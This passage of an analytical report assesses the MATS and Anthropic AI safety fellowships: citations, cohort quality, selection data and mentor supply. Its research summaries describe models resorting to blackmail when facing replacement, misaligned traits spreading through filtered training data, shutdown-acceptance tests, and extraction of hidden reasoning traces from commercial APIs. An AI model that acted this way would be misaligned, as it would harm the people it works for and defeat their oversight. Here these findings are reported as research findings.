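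Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, which would be between nine and 13 people if the cohort had the planned 10 to 15. The lower rate since then may not mean much, because some recent fellows are probably still writing up their results.

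### What the citation totals hide

MATS's publications average about 79 citations each, but most have fewer. Their h-index is 59, so the 156 or so publications outside the top 59 have at most 59 citations each, and the top 59 must average at least 132.

Individual papers vary even more. MATS lists 331 citations for *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues), 53 for *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues), and none for *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso). All three are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

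MATS also tracks what fellows publish after the programme. The table separates fellows who did only the main programme from those who also did an extension.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension | Mean citations, main programme only | Mean citations, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 42 | 46 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 33 | 38 |
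| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 | 19 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 1 | 8 |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 2 | – |

In most of these groups, the median fellow had one or two publications. The Winter 2026 fellows had had only about six months to publish, so their 14% is weak evidence of how they will do.

If the averages are per fellow, the 382 people in the table have about 6,800 citations between them, even counting a paper's citations once for each fellow who wrote it. Most of MATS's 17,000 citations would then come from the first four cohorts, which had about 154 fellows. The two counts may cover somewhat different papers, but the gap is large. A donor shouldn't expect a new cohort to match the programme's average soon.

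Conference papers are a rough measure of the quality of fellows' research. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 64% of respondents had published something since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a top conference. Both figures are probably too high, as are the survey's placement figures.

MATS's citation totals also include papers on which fellows were a small part of the team. Its research page lists a well-known 2023 paper on sycophancy (the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users) that had one fellow among its 19 authors. A 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, had one fellow among its eight authors.

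These two papers aren't typical of recent work. Of the 18 items on the page dated from mid-September to mid-November 2026, 14 list a fellow as first author, a position that usually goes to the person who did most of the work. Five of the 18 introduce a benchmark or a framework for testing models. Others cover topics such as hidden goals, cyberattacks and how to tell from a data centre's power use whether someone is training a large model there.

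Governance fellows produce research too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of AI agents already in use. MATS paid stipends to two of its contributors. One of them led the project, developed its methodology and ran the data collection, while two senior researchers supervised.

### What fellows found, and who did the work

Two of the best-known projects from Anthropic's programme study how models might go wrong. In the first, on agentic misalignment, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. In some scenarios, the model faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Models from several developers responded with harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke conflict, the experiment shows what these models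 could do under pressure but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

In the second project, on subliminal learning, fellows tested whether a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only if both models started from the same base model. This matters because developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and reading that output wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem.

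Other researchers have since disputed how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The paper concentrates on models whose weights are public, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its training service works. That also makes it harder to tell whether LoRA explains the effect in OpenAI's models, where it appeared reliably in the original experiments.

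Anthropic credits both projects to fellows without separating their work from their mentors'. The division of labour is much clearer in a third project from the same programme. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason for longer can give worse answers. Six of the 14 authors were Anthropic fellows, including Gema, who led the project, developed the tasks, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Ethan Perez of Anthropic oversaw the project and gave detailed guidance on the direction, experiments and writing.

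In one task, the model read that it had, say, an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant mathematics, and had to answer how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as it reasoned longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions.

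The result for Claude is more convincing than the one for DeepSeek. To study natural reasoning, the researchers collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. But a model might reason for longer because it is confused, so the length could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. The researchers therefore also told models how much to reason. Claude's accuracy still fell with longer reasoning, but DeepSeek's sharp drop didn't appear.

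In a safety test from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how it felt about being shut down. It chose the answer accepting shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. OpenAI's o3 chose that answer slightly more often when it reasoned more. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend, so the finding is mainly a reason to test models at several reasoning lengths.

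*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a MATS project from the same summer, studied which sentences in a model's written reasoning matter most. The researchers had the model continue 100 times from a given sentence, then another 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They measured the original sentence's importance by how much the final answers differed between the two sets, excluding cases where the new sentence meant much the same as the original.

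By this measure, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts a model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations higher. The new method has an advantage because a calculation may be the inevitable result of a plan made several sentences earlier. In one example, where the older method failed to identify the important sentence, a model working out how many binary digits a number has was heading for the wrong answer, 20. In its thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to the right answer, 19.

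Two other methods, based on which earlier sentences the model attended to, gave broadly similar results, though the correlations were modest. The main analysis used 20 pieces of reasoning from one model on ten mathematics problems, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

Bogdan and Macar, the two fellows, did the research, engineering and writing. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor. Arthur Conmy, the other senior author, proposed one of the paper's central ideas, which was to remove a sentence and sample again. Mentored projects are supposed to work this way, but it means a good paper doesn't prove that a fellow can come up with a good research question alone.

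### New organisations

Some fellows contribute more by starting organisations than by writing papers. According to Kidd, 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni (about 30 people) have founded an AI safety organisation or team. The number of new organisations is probably lower, since some alumni co-founded the same organisation and some teams may be part of existing organisations. MATS's examples include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs.

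Apollo and Timaeus, the two organisations that MATS mentions most often, came from the same cohort. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo among the alumni of Winter 2022–23. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, was in Evan Hubinger's stream in the same cohort and its extension. According to MATS, Hoogland became interested in the subject that Timaeus now studies during that time. Later cohorts have had less time to build well-known organisations, so it's too early to say that this one was exceptional.

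Nobody has measured how much of MATS's value comes from its most successful alumni, but the share could be large. As a made-up example, if each founder contributed as much as ten other fellows, the 10% who became founders would account for just over half of the total. The founders also differ greatly, and a few successful organisations could matter more than all the others.

Most of the value comes from a few founders, but nobody can reliably pick them in advance, so the other places aren't a waste of money. The average is still a poor guide to what an extra place is worth. If MATS already admits most of the applicants likely to start something important, a larger cohort will mainly add people who write one or two papers. A donor deciding whether to pay for 20 more places should probably value each at less than the average for past fellows, counting Apollo in that average.

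### Do short projects lead to shallow work?

One MATS mentor who walked around the poster session at the end of a recent cohort thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor accepted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but saw few projects even heading toward it.

The mentor thought incentives were partly to blame. A mentor may want a fellow to spend the summer thinking, but the fellow will soon be looking for a job, and a finished result is easier to show an employer. This mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety. The internship produced only some blog posts, but the mentor believes it encouraged deeper thinking later, and has since chosen fellows who seem happy to work the same way.

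Mentors who help fellows find a research question seem to be uncommon. One applicant with no technical background looked for a stream that would involve thinking, writing and being challenged until a good question emerged, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

Programmes also encourage quick results directly. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper within six months. The programme now lasts four months, and its goal is still a public output such as a paper submission, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. A fellow with that deadline would take a risk by choosing a question that might need a year.

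The usual reply is that research often continues after the main programme. Most MATS fellows now go on to an extension, and many did even when extensions were shorter. MATS's *Winter 2024* page gives a 72% acceptance rate for that cohort's extension. The posters therefore show many projects before they are finished.

MATS's publication data offer some support for this reply. In all four cohorts with figures for both groups, fellows who did an extension were more likely to publish. But MATS chooses who gets an extension, so these fellows may already have been stronger or had more promising projects. In the two oldest cohorts, whose papers have had the most time to be cited, extension fellows averaged 10 to 15% more citations than the others. That is a small difference for a selected group with extra time, although citations are a poor measure of depth.

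Fellows can do deeper work. One fellow led *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), a theoretical paper about what an agent's estimates of future reward reveal about its picture of the world. The fellow designed the method, proved the results, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, but also had a separate PhD fellowship, so MATS wasn't the only source of time and money.

A quick project can also be important if it finds a flaw that companies need to know about. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which MATS dates to August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues studied the encrypted blocks in which AI companies hide their models' reasoning. They gave a block to a weaker model from the same company and got it to write out the contents. This worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also decoded blocks that people had posted publicly and recovered 182 credentials, such as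 passwords or access keys. Two of the eight authors, including Panfilov, were fellows.

The complaint is strongest for problems that nobody yet knows how to test. An extension gives a fellow time to finish a project, but the fellow usually chose it in the first few weeks, with a poster due at the end of the summer. If the original question was a safe one, another year may only produce a more thorough answer.

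## Did the quality of fellows fall as cohorts grew?

Mentors' ratings give no sign that MATS fellows got worse between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026, but the ratings don't go back to the first cohorts, and MATS hardly grew in the period they cover. The kind of person MATS looks for has changed more clearly. MATS and one of its most outspoken critics agree that it has shifted towards people who are good at machine-learning experiments and that its fellows spend less time on the bigger questions about AI risk, but they disagree about whether this is a decline.

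### Early worries about growth

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalls an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field. Oliver Habryka was having similar doubts at Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong. Since August 2021 Lightcone had run offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes, including MATS fellows. It closed them in March 2023, largely because Habryka was no longer sure that helping this community grow was good for the world. He and Ben Pace explained the decision in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

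Habryka wrote in October 2022 that people were starting to treat skill in machine learning as if it were skill in alignment. Pace worried more about motives, and thought many newcomers mainly wanted an interesting, well-paid job. He also disliked how MATS fellows had come to the offices, many of them for two and a half months. He would have preferred to get to know people at a four-day workshop and then invest in a smaller number of the best.

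Lightcone already had complaints about the early cohorts, which Habryka later called better than the recent ones. He also admitted that some of his unease might come from seeing his community become more professional, and that people who feel this way often invent clever reasons for preferring the past.

In May 2023, Kidd responded to critics of growth in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, calling their concerns "real and important". One concern was that programmes were bringing in too many people who held naive views or deferred too readily to others.

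Kidd answered partly by describing how MATS recruited and selected fellows. MATS required fellows to know the material in an introductory AI safety course, though in a comment he described this knowledge only as something the ideal applicant would have. The application made people engage with difficult safety questions, and the stipend was much lower than industry internship pay. MATS also advertised mainly by word of mouth and within the AI safety community.

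A month into the MATS programme, each fellow wrote a research plan that named a specific threat and explained how the project would help address it. MATS mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each other. It told fellows to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them ("download but don't defer").

Some entry barriers were already weakening. For Summer 2023, MATS advertised on Twitter and on a popular educator's YouTube and TikTok channels. Kidd said MATS had expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but hadn't yet seen a flood of applications from those sources. Low pay also puts off fewer careerists now that a fellowship can lead to a very well-paid job at a frontier lab.

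### The argument between Kidd and Habryka

By November 2025 Kidd had less sympathy for the worry about dilution, writing in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he didn't "really understand this concern". He argued that grantmakers and selective programmes can still insist on high standards if outreach attracts weaker people, and that growth might even raise the average, since most talented people are outside the field. If the average did fall, he expected a bigger field to achieve more in total.

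Habryka replied in the comments that filtering gets harder as more people want to get in. He argued that the people a programme is trying to keep out believe they deserve its money, so they learn to look like good applicants, and every sign of quality becomes less reliable. He compared this to elite universities, which face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its admission bar in every programme for four years, and that he didn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants.

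This astonished Habryka, who thought it "very very obvious" that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, and that they lost interest when the conversation turned to strategy. He added that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows but contributed less to the field.

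Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience. He pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025, and said mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had "consistently increased".

One person in the discussion, who had been a fellow in both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The 2023 cohort had a few very impressive people, more than the 2025 cohort did, but it also had more very incompetent ones. Habryka's claim about existential risk seemed "somewhat true" to this former fellow, who had met people in 2025 who had apparently never thought about the subject. Most of the 2025 cohort was very concerned about it, though, and in an informal poll a significant minority said they had pre-ordered a new book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about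 it.

This is the most useful testimony in the discussion because it comes from someone who saw both cohorts from the inside. It suggests that the later cohort had fewer very weak fellows but also fewer outstanding ones. That could matter a lot if most of a cohort's value comes from a few people. A programme could raise the quality of its typical fellow and still produce fewer founders like those of Apollo and Timaeus.

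Another commenter attributed the change to the pool of applicants. The first cohorts could draw on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had never had a programme like MATS to apply to. Once most of them had taken part, later cohorts had to recruit people who were newer to the subject. This would have happened even if MATS had kept the same standards. Familiarity may also have affected Habryka's impressions, since some of the early fellows worked in Lightcone's offices and he probably knew them better.

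Other commenters argued about whether high standards are enough to protect a growing field. One cited "Eternal September", an old internet term for newcomers arriving faster than a community can pass on what it knows. Filtering newcomers takes skilled people's time and leads programmes to overlook some good candidates. It also doesn't protect local groups, where future applicants learn from their peers before they reach MATS.

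A commenter who works in field-building replied that investment banks and consulting firms attract plenty of people who will say anything to get in, and still seem to do fine. But the commenter accepted that AI safety has a harder job, because it's less obvious who is doing useful work. A trading firm finds out fairly quickly if someone loses money, but it may take years to learn whether an alignment project helped.

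### Why a low acceptance rate doesn't settle it

If an extra 1,000 weak candidates apply to MATS and it rejects them all, its acceptance rate falls but the fellows are the same people.

Habryka objected instead that MATS's prestige attracts people who are good at gaming admissions, so he would expect the acceptance rate to fall. The fall doesn't support his view either, since the rate would fall at any programme that was becoming better known. Kidd told another commenter that he hadn't meant the acceptance rate as evidence by itself, only as part of the full picture.

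A lower acceptance rate can improve a cohort, but the size of the gain depends on how well MATS judges applicants. Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve and MATS's judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with it, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. If MATS took the 33% of applicants it rated highest, the average fellow would be about 0.55 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with about 1.06 if it took the top 4.3%.

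The tougher competition would therefore raise the quality of fellows by about half a standard deviation, provided the applicants were as good as before. If the average applicant had got worse by more than that, the fellows would have got worse too. Nobody has measured how applicants' quality changed between 2022 and 2025. The share with doctorates rose between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026, so at least their formal qualifications didn't get worse over those years.

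Kidd's comparison also doesn't show when the admission rate fell. It was already about 8% of completed applications in Summer 2024, and about 7% in Summer 2025. The Summer 2026 rate was 5.4%, which probably counts applications at the same stage as the 4.3% figure for Summer 2025. If so, admission became slightly easier in 2026, the year of the largest cohort.

### What the mentors' ratings show

The best data come from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses from May 2026 of records from the Summer 2024 to Summer 2026 cohorts. It isn't on MATS's website and appears to be partly machine-written. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, so the tables deserve more trust. The table below combines mentor ratings from one of the analyses, MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, with approximate acceptance rates worked out from cohort sizes and completed applications.

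| Cohort | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 8% | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | 9% | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 7% | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | about 100 | 8% | 7.52 | 40% |

These ratings don't fit either side's account very well. Kidd said in November 2025, before the Winter 2026 cohort started, that mentor ratings had consistently increased. But in the three cohorts before that one, the average rose slightly and then fell back. Kidd could still be right if ratings were lower before Summer 2024, a period the analysis doesn't cover. Habryka described a steady decline over the last few cohorts, which should have shown up in these ratings if mentors value what he values.

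Ratings rose in Winter 2026, when the share of fellows rated 8 or higher was about 14 percentage points above the average for the previous three cohorts, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. MATS describes this share as hovering around 25 to 35%, but its own figures include 22% and 40%. The 22% is for Summer 2024, yet the top quarter of that cohort is listed in the same table as rated 8.12 or above, so at least one of the figures is wrong. If the true share for Summer 2024 was 25% or more, the Winter 2026 rise was a little smaller.

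The rise in Winter 2026 might also reflect a change in the mentors. Mentors join and leave, and nobody makes sure that one mentor's 8 means the same as another's. Habryka suspected that ratings were going up because more mentors wanted "basically just ML skill" and MATS had become good at finding it. Kidd said this was basically correct, and called it "a feature, not a bug". Habryka asked whether MATS had ratings over time for individual mentors, which would be a much better test because it would compare ratings from the same person.

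A larger problem is that cohorts grew by only about a tenth over these four programmes. The biggest recent jumps came in Summer 2024 and Summer 2026, but the analysis has no ratings from before the first jump and came out before the Summer 2026 cohort began. The ratings therefore show that fellows' quality held up while MATS stayed about the same size, but not whether it held up when MATS grew rapidly.

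### What the coding test predicted

If applicants were learning to game admissions, admissions tests should be poor predictors of how fellows perform. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a coding test that applicants took for three cohorts, from Winter 2024–25 to Winter 2026.

The test predicted admission fairly well. Its AUC (the chance that a successful applicant scored higher than an unsuccessful one) was 71%, 70% and 78% in the three cohorts. Guessing would give 50%.

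But fellows who did better on the test didn't get better ratings from their mentors. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, all close to zero, and each was based on only 57 to 71 fellows.

Mentors only rate people who got in, so this is weaker support for Habryka than it seems. MATS had already turned down many of the weakest coders, so fellows differed less in coding skill than applicants did, and any real link between skill and performance would look weaker (statisticians call this range restriction). Anyone who got in with a low coding score also probably had some other strength that made up for it. The test could therefore be useful for judging applicants even if it appears useless among fellows.

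*MATS fellow selection* recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. That may be sensible, but the results don't mean MATS could admit people who can't code and expect them to do as well. The analysts also gave a zero to any applicant marked as having cheated on the test, which is a small sign of the gaming that worries Habryka, but they don't say how many there were.

### How well can MATS pick fellows?

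The rest of the application didn't predict ratings very well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that its models accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in fellows' ratings (R-squared) in the same three cohorts.

The first model used only the coding score, education and a count of the applicant's relevant skills. From Summer 2025, the models also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical ability and motivation to work on AI safety. These scores probably help, but some of the improvement comes from fitting chance patterns. Even a model with seven meaningless measures would be expected to account for 11 to 13% of the differences in groups this small. On the other hand, everyone in the data had already been through selection, and this restricted range makes applications look less informative than they are.

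MATS says that selection can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. This weakens Kidd's argument that strict selection can protect MATS from a weaker pool of applicants, but it also weakens the argument that bigger cohorts must be much worse. If MATS can't tell its 120th choice from its 200th, many of the people it turns down are about as good as some of those it takes.

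As a rough estimate from the bell-curve example, if MATS had doubled its Summer 2026 cohort to 240 from the same applicants, the average fellow would have been about 0.16 standard deviations worse. That is probably about 0.2 points on the mentors' ten-point scale, less than the difference between the Summer 2025 and Winter 2026 cohorts. This assumes that the extra fellows would have had equally good mentors.

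### Skill at experiments or understanding of the risk?

Mentors rate fellows on their knowledge of AI safety, commitment to the mission, skill in the research area, and ability to carry out research. The first two matter to Habryka, but the table above shows only the average of all four, so fellows' technical ratings could have risen while their ratings for safety knowledge fell.

The separate ratings might not be much help anyway. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that between 60 and 69% of the variation in the four ratings comes from a single factor, roughly how good the mentor thinks the fellow is overall. This is a halo effect, in which a mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments may also give a high mark for safety knowledge without ever having discussed the subject. A second pattern accounts for another 21 to 23% of the variation in every cohort,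 but the analysis misreports this as 10 to 15% and dismisses it as too small to interpret. The pattern could reflect a real difference between technical skill and understanding of the risk, which would be worth checking.

MATS has chosen to emphasise technical skill. After the Winter 2023–24 cohort, Rocket and colleagues planned to test the software engineering skills of more applicants and change the format of the discussion groups on AI safety strategy. In Summer 2026, the main score for applicants to the empirical track was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. No part of that score specifically measured understanding of why AI might be dangerous, although MATS seems to have separately scored applicants' explanations of how their work would help.

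Kidd said MATS had tried many times to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows were less interested in them than in its seminars. He thinks it's good that fellows now spend more of their time on experiments. He also accepted that a smaller share of fellows now seem to be Connectors, MATS's term for people who come up with new research agendas, rather than Iterators, who run experiments on existing ones. But he thought the number of strong Connectors had generally gone up because cohorts are bigger. That is quite possible. The Summer 2025 cohort was about three times the size of the Summer 2022 one, so the number would have grown even if the share had halved.

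Habryka cares about motivation mainly because people who aren't worried about existential risk may go wherever the pay and prestige are, and much of both is at companies building more powerful AI. But he and Kidd disagree less on this than their first exchange suggests. In the same discussion, the mentor who found most of the MATS posters shallow said that concern about existential risk isn't a good test for technical researchers, and preferred people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Habryka replied that he had mainly been thinking of who he would hire at Lightcone. He felt "a lot less strongly" about the field as a whole, and said he could get excited about a programme aimed at that kind of understanding.

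MATS could fairly easily check whether half of fellows really can't explain the risk. The person who attended in both 2023 and 2025 suggested that applicants answer basic questions without internet access, such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. Applicants would soon learn to prepare for this test. Fellows would have less reason to prepare if MATS asked the questions at the end of the programme and the answers didn't affect their extension.

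MATS could compare past cohorts using the research plans in which fellows explain the threat they are working on. Reviewers already score these plans, but the scoring system has changed so much that the average went from about 80 in Summer 2025 to 2.8 in Winter 2026. If reviewers graded old and new plans together, without knowing which cohort each came from, MATS could find out whether recent fellows explain the risk less well than early ones.

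## Are there enough mentors?

MATS has more willing mentors than it can use at its present size. For Winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned to take only 80. Kidd said in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in Summer 2022 but only 27% for Winter 2026. Yet Rocket and colleagues called mentor time the programme's "limiting constraint", and Kidd has written of "a scarce group of mentors".

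Both descriptions can be true. Plenty of researchers would like to mentor, but there are too few whom MATS's advisers rate highly and who also have time for several fellows.

The fall in the acceptance rate from 100% to 27% also exaggerates the change. MATS had only seven mentors in Summer 2022, and Kidd approached at least some of the early mentors himself, so few people probably applied uninvited. MATS accepted 38 of the 87 people who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25 (44%), and about half of the 115 who applied for Summer 2025. Most of the recent fall therefore came between Summer 2025 and Winter 2026.

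### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, the advisers choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. For Winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety non-profits, frontier labs, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

Each adviser rated applicants out of ten, mostly in fields the adviser knew well. Advisers could also give a minimum and an ideal number of fellows for each applicant, state their confidence, and declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four ratings.

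MATS generally accepted prospective mentors whose average rating from its advisers was 7 or higher. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers shared certain biases. It then divided places among the mentors based on the advisers' ratings and the number of places they suggested for each. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their former fellows and from its own research managers.

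| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows per accepted mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 2.6 |

Interpretability researchers were the least likely to be accepted as mentors, but those accepted got the most fellows. Mechanistic interpretability had featured in 37% of fellows' talks the previous winter, after which MATS decided to support less of it. Some of the 17 rejected interpretability researchers may have been good mentors in an overcrowded subject.

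Governance mentors got the fewest fellows each. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the selection committee, which had grown to 20 to 40 people by early 2026, has tended to rate governance researchers fairly low, even though many of its members are governance researchers themselves. He thinks governance research is harder to do well, because it's less obvious what anyone could act on.

MATS filled 77 of its 80 places. Some mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them, and although it gave extra places to other mentors and added people from its waiting list, this didn't fully close the gap. The shortfall is odd for a programme that turned away more than half of its would-be mentors. The most likely explanation is timing, since a mentor who joins late has little time to select fellows. But it also shows that some of the mentors MATS most wanted had time for fewer fellows than it offered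 them.

### What a rejection says about a mentor

The 87 applicants asked for an average of 2.6 fellows each. If the 38 successful ones were typical, they wanted about 97 fellows and got 77, so they could have supervised perhaps 20 more. The applicants MATS turned down would then have asked for about 125, or about 85% of the unmet demand. Whether MATS has a large reserve of supervision therefore depends on how good those applicants are.

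Some of the applicants MATS rejected must be good enough. MATS set its cut-offs at 5 and 7 partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so with money for 120 it would presumably have set them lower. An applicant who averaged 6.5 might have missed out only because of the cohort's size.

The ratings could also be wrong. Nobody has published a comparison of advisers' ratings with how the mentors' fellows later did, and ratings based on a track record are bound to miss people who haven't built one yet. In the founders discussion, Kidd reminded the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that he had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first approached him. A committee choosing from 200 applicants might not have picked him, but Nanda has since worked with about 60 MATS fellows, and Kidd now considers him one of the field's most influential mentors.

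Another participant accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment, in favour of people doing easy but useless work. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors. He thought both did important research, but one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow, and both had a lot of support from another programme. The critic agreed that those were the two and admitted not knowing the details, but still thought MATS shouldn't hide behind a committee when most of the field has its priorities wrong.

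Two cases don't amount to a purge, but the criticism does point to a weakness in letting established researchers decide who else gets to train people. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers for Winter 2024–25, and at least five of them have been MATS mentors. MATS disregarded any ratings they gave themselves, but they could still favour research that resembles their own. Choosing a few lower-rated mentors for diversity helps if MATS's staff can tell unfashionable ideas from bad ones.

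### What mentors give up and what they gain

Mentoring takes time that researchers would otherwise spend on their own work. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed mentors in Winter 2023–24, 95% said another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Only 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows, which suggests that most could have taken on one more without supervising the rest less well.

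The fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, with a median of two. With 63 fellows and 23 mentors, the average comes to about eight hours a week per mentor, or a full working day. The true figure was probably lower, because a one-hour meeting with three fellows counts as three hours in this calculation.

Some fellows got much less. One had a remote mentor who, towards the end, met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and gave almost no help with the project. By contrast, *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, an advertisement for a MATS stream, promises every fellow a weekly 45-minute meeting with each of the two mentors, as well as a team lunch. In one of the biosecurity streams that MATS ran in autumn 2026, the mentor offered 30 to 60 minutes a week and expected a postdoc or PhD student from the same group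 to give feedback about as often.

In return, mentors get help with their research. One said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods wouldn't have happened without MATS. But many more mentors expected the programme to advance their own research agenda than found that it had. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks.

Mentors also get plenty of time to assess people they might hire. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, found a researcher for her agenda through an earlier cohort. Mentors learn to supervise, too. One planned to take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two, and estimated that MATS had brought this kind of growth forward by three to six months. This directly increases the supply of mentors, a benefit that is easy to overlook when counting fellows.

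These benefits help explain why so many people apply to be mentors. Mentoring is also a much smaller commitment than employing someone. Two hours a week for 12 weeks is 24 hours. A manager who spent two hours a week on a new employee for three years, at 46 working weeks a year, would spend 276 hours, and would also have to find the salary and deal with any poor performance. The gap is smaller when a fellow gets an extension, but mentors meet fellows less often during that phase, and MATS handles the money. A researcher may be happy to take on two fellows for a summer but have no room to manage another permanent employee, so there can be a surplus of mentors while hiring organisations are short of senior supervisors.

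### What research managers take off mentors

MATS first tried research management in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Each week, a staff member met each of his fellows, asked about their progress, obstacles, compute needs and feedback for Perez, and summarised the answers in a report. Perez said the notes provided "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins. The new system replaced most of the optional coaching MATS had offered fellows, which usually involved no contact with the mentor.

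The reports were useful because fellows don't tell their mentors everything. A mentor's opinion affects whether a fellow gets an extension, so fellows have a good reason to hide problems from their mentors. One mentor said the research manager had picked up small problems and dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all. Another switched from group to individual meetings after the research manager passed on feedback from fellows.

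The median mentor valued the service at $3,000 over the programme, compared with $1,000 for the median fellow. But mentors gained a median of only four productive hours over the ten weeks, and an average of about nine. Supervising one more fellow for two hours a week would take 20 hours, which is the combined gain of five typical mentors, or of a little over two using the average.

Research managers therefore seem to improve supervision more than they expand it. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have given fellows the same support as the research managers did, 57% said "probably not", so fellows wouldn't otherwise have had much of this help. Research managers could still allow a programme to use weaker mentors, such as people who know their subject but are bad at planning projects or noticing that someone is stuck. But two-fifths of the mentors who had a research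 manager wanted the manager to have more research experience, and people with both research and management skills are also hard to find.

Fellows also get help from their peers. In that cohort, 38% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest chose their peers. A shortage of good mentors would hurt less where fellows learn a lot from one another, which is an advantage of an office in Berkeley over a remote programme.

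### Are mentors more stretched than they were?

At MATS, the average number of fellows per mentor has fallen with every cohort for which both numbers are known since Winter 2023–24.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
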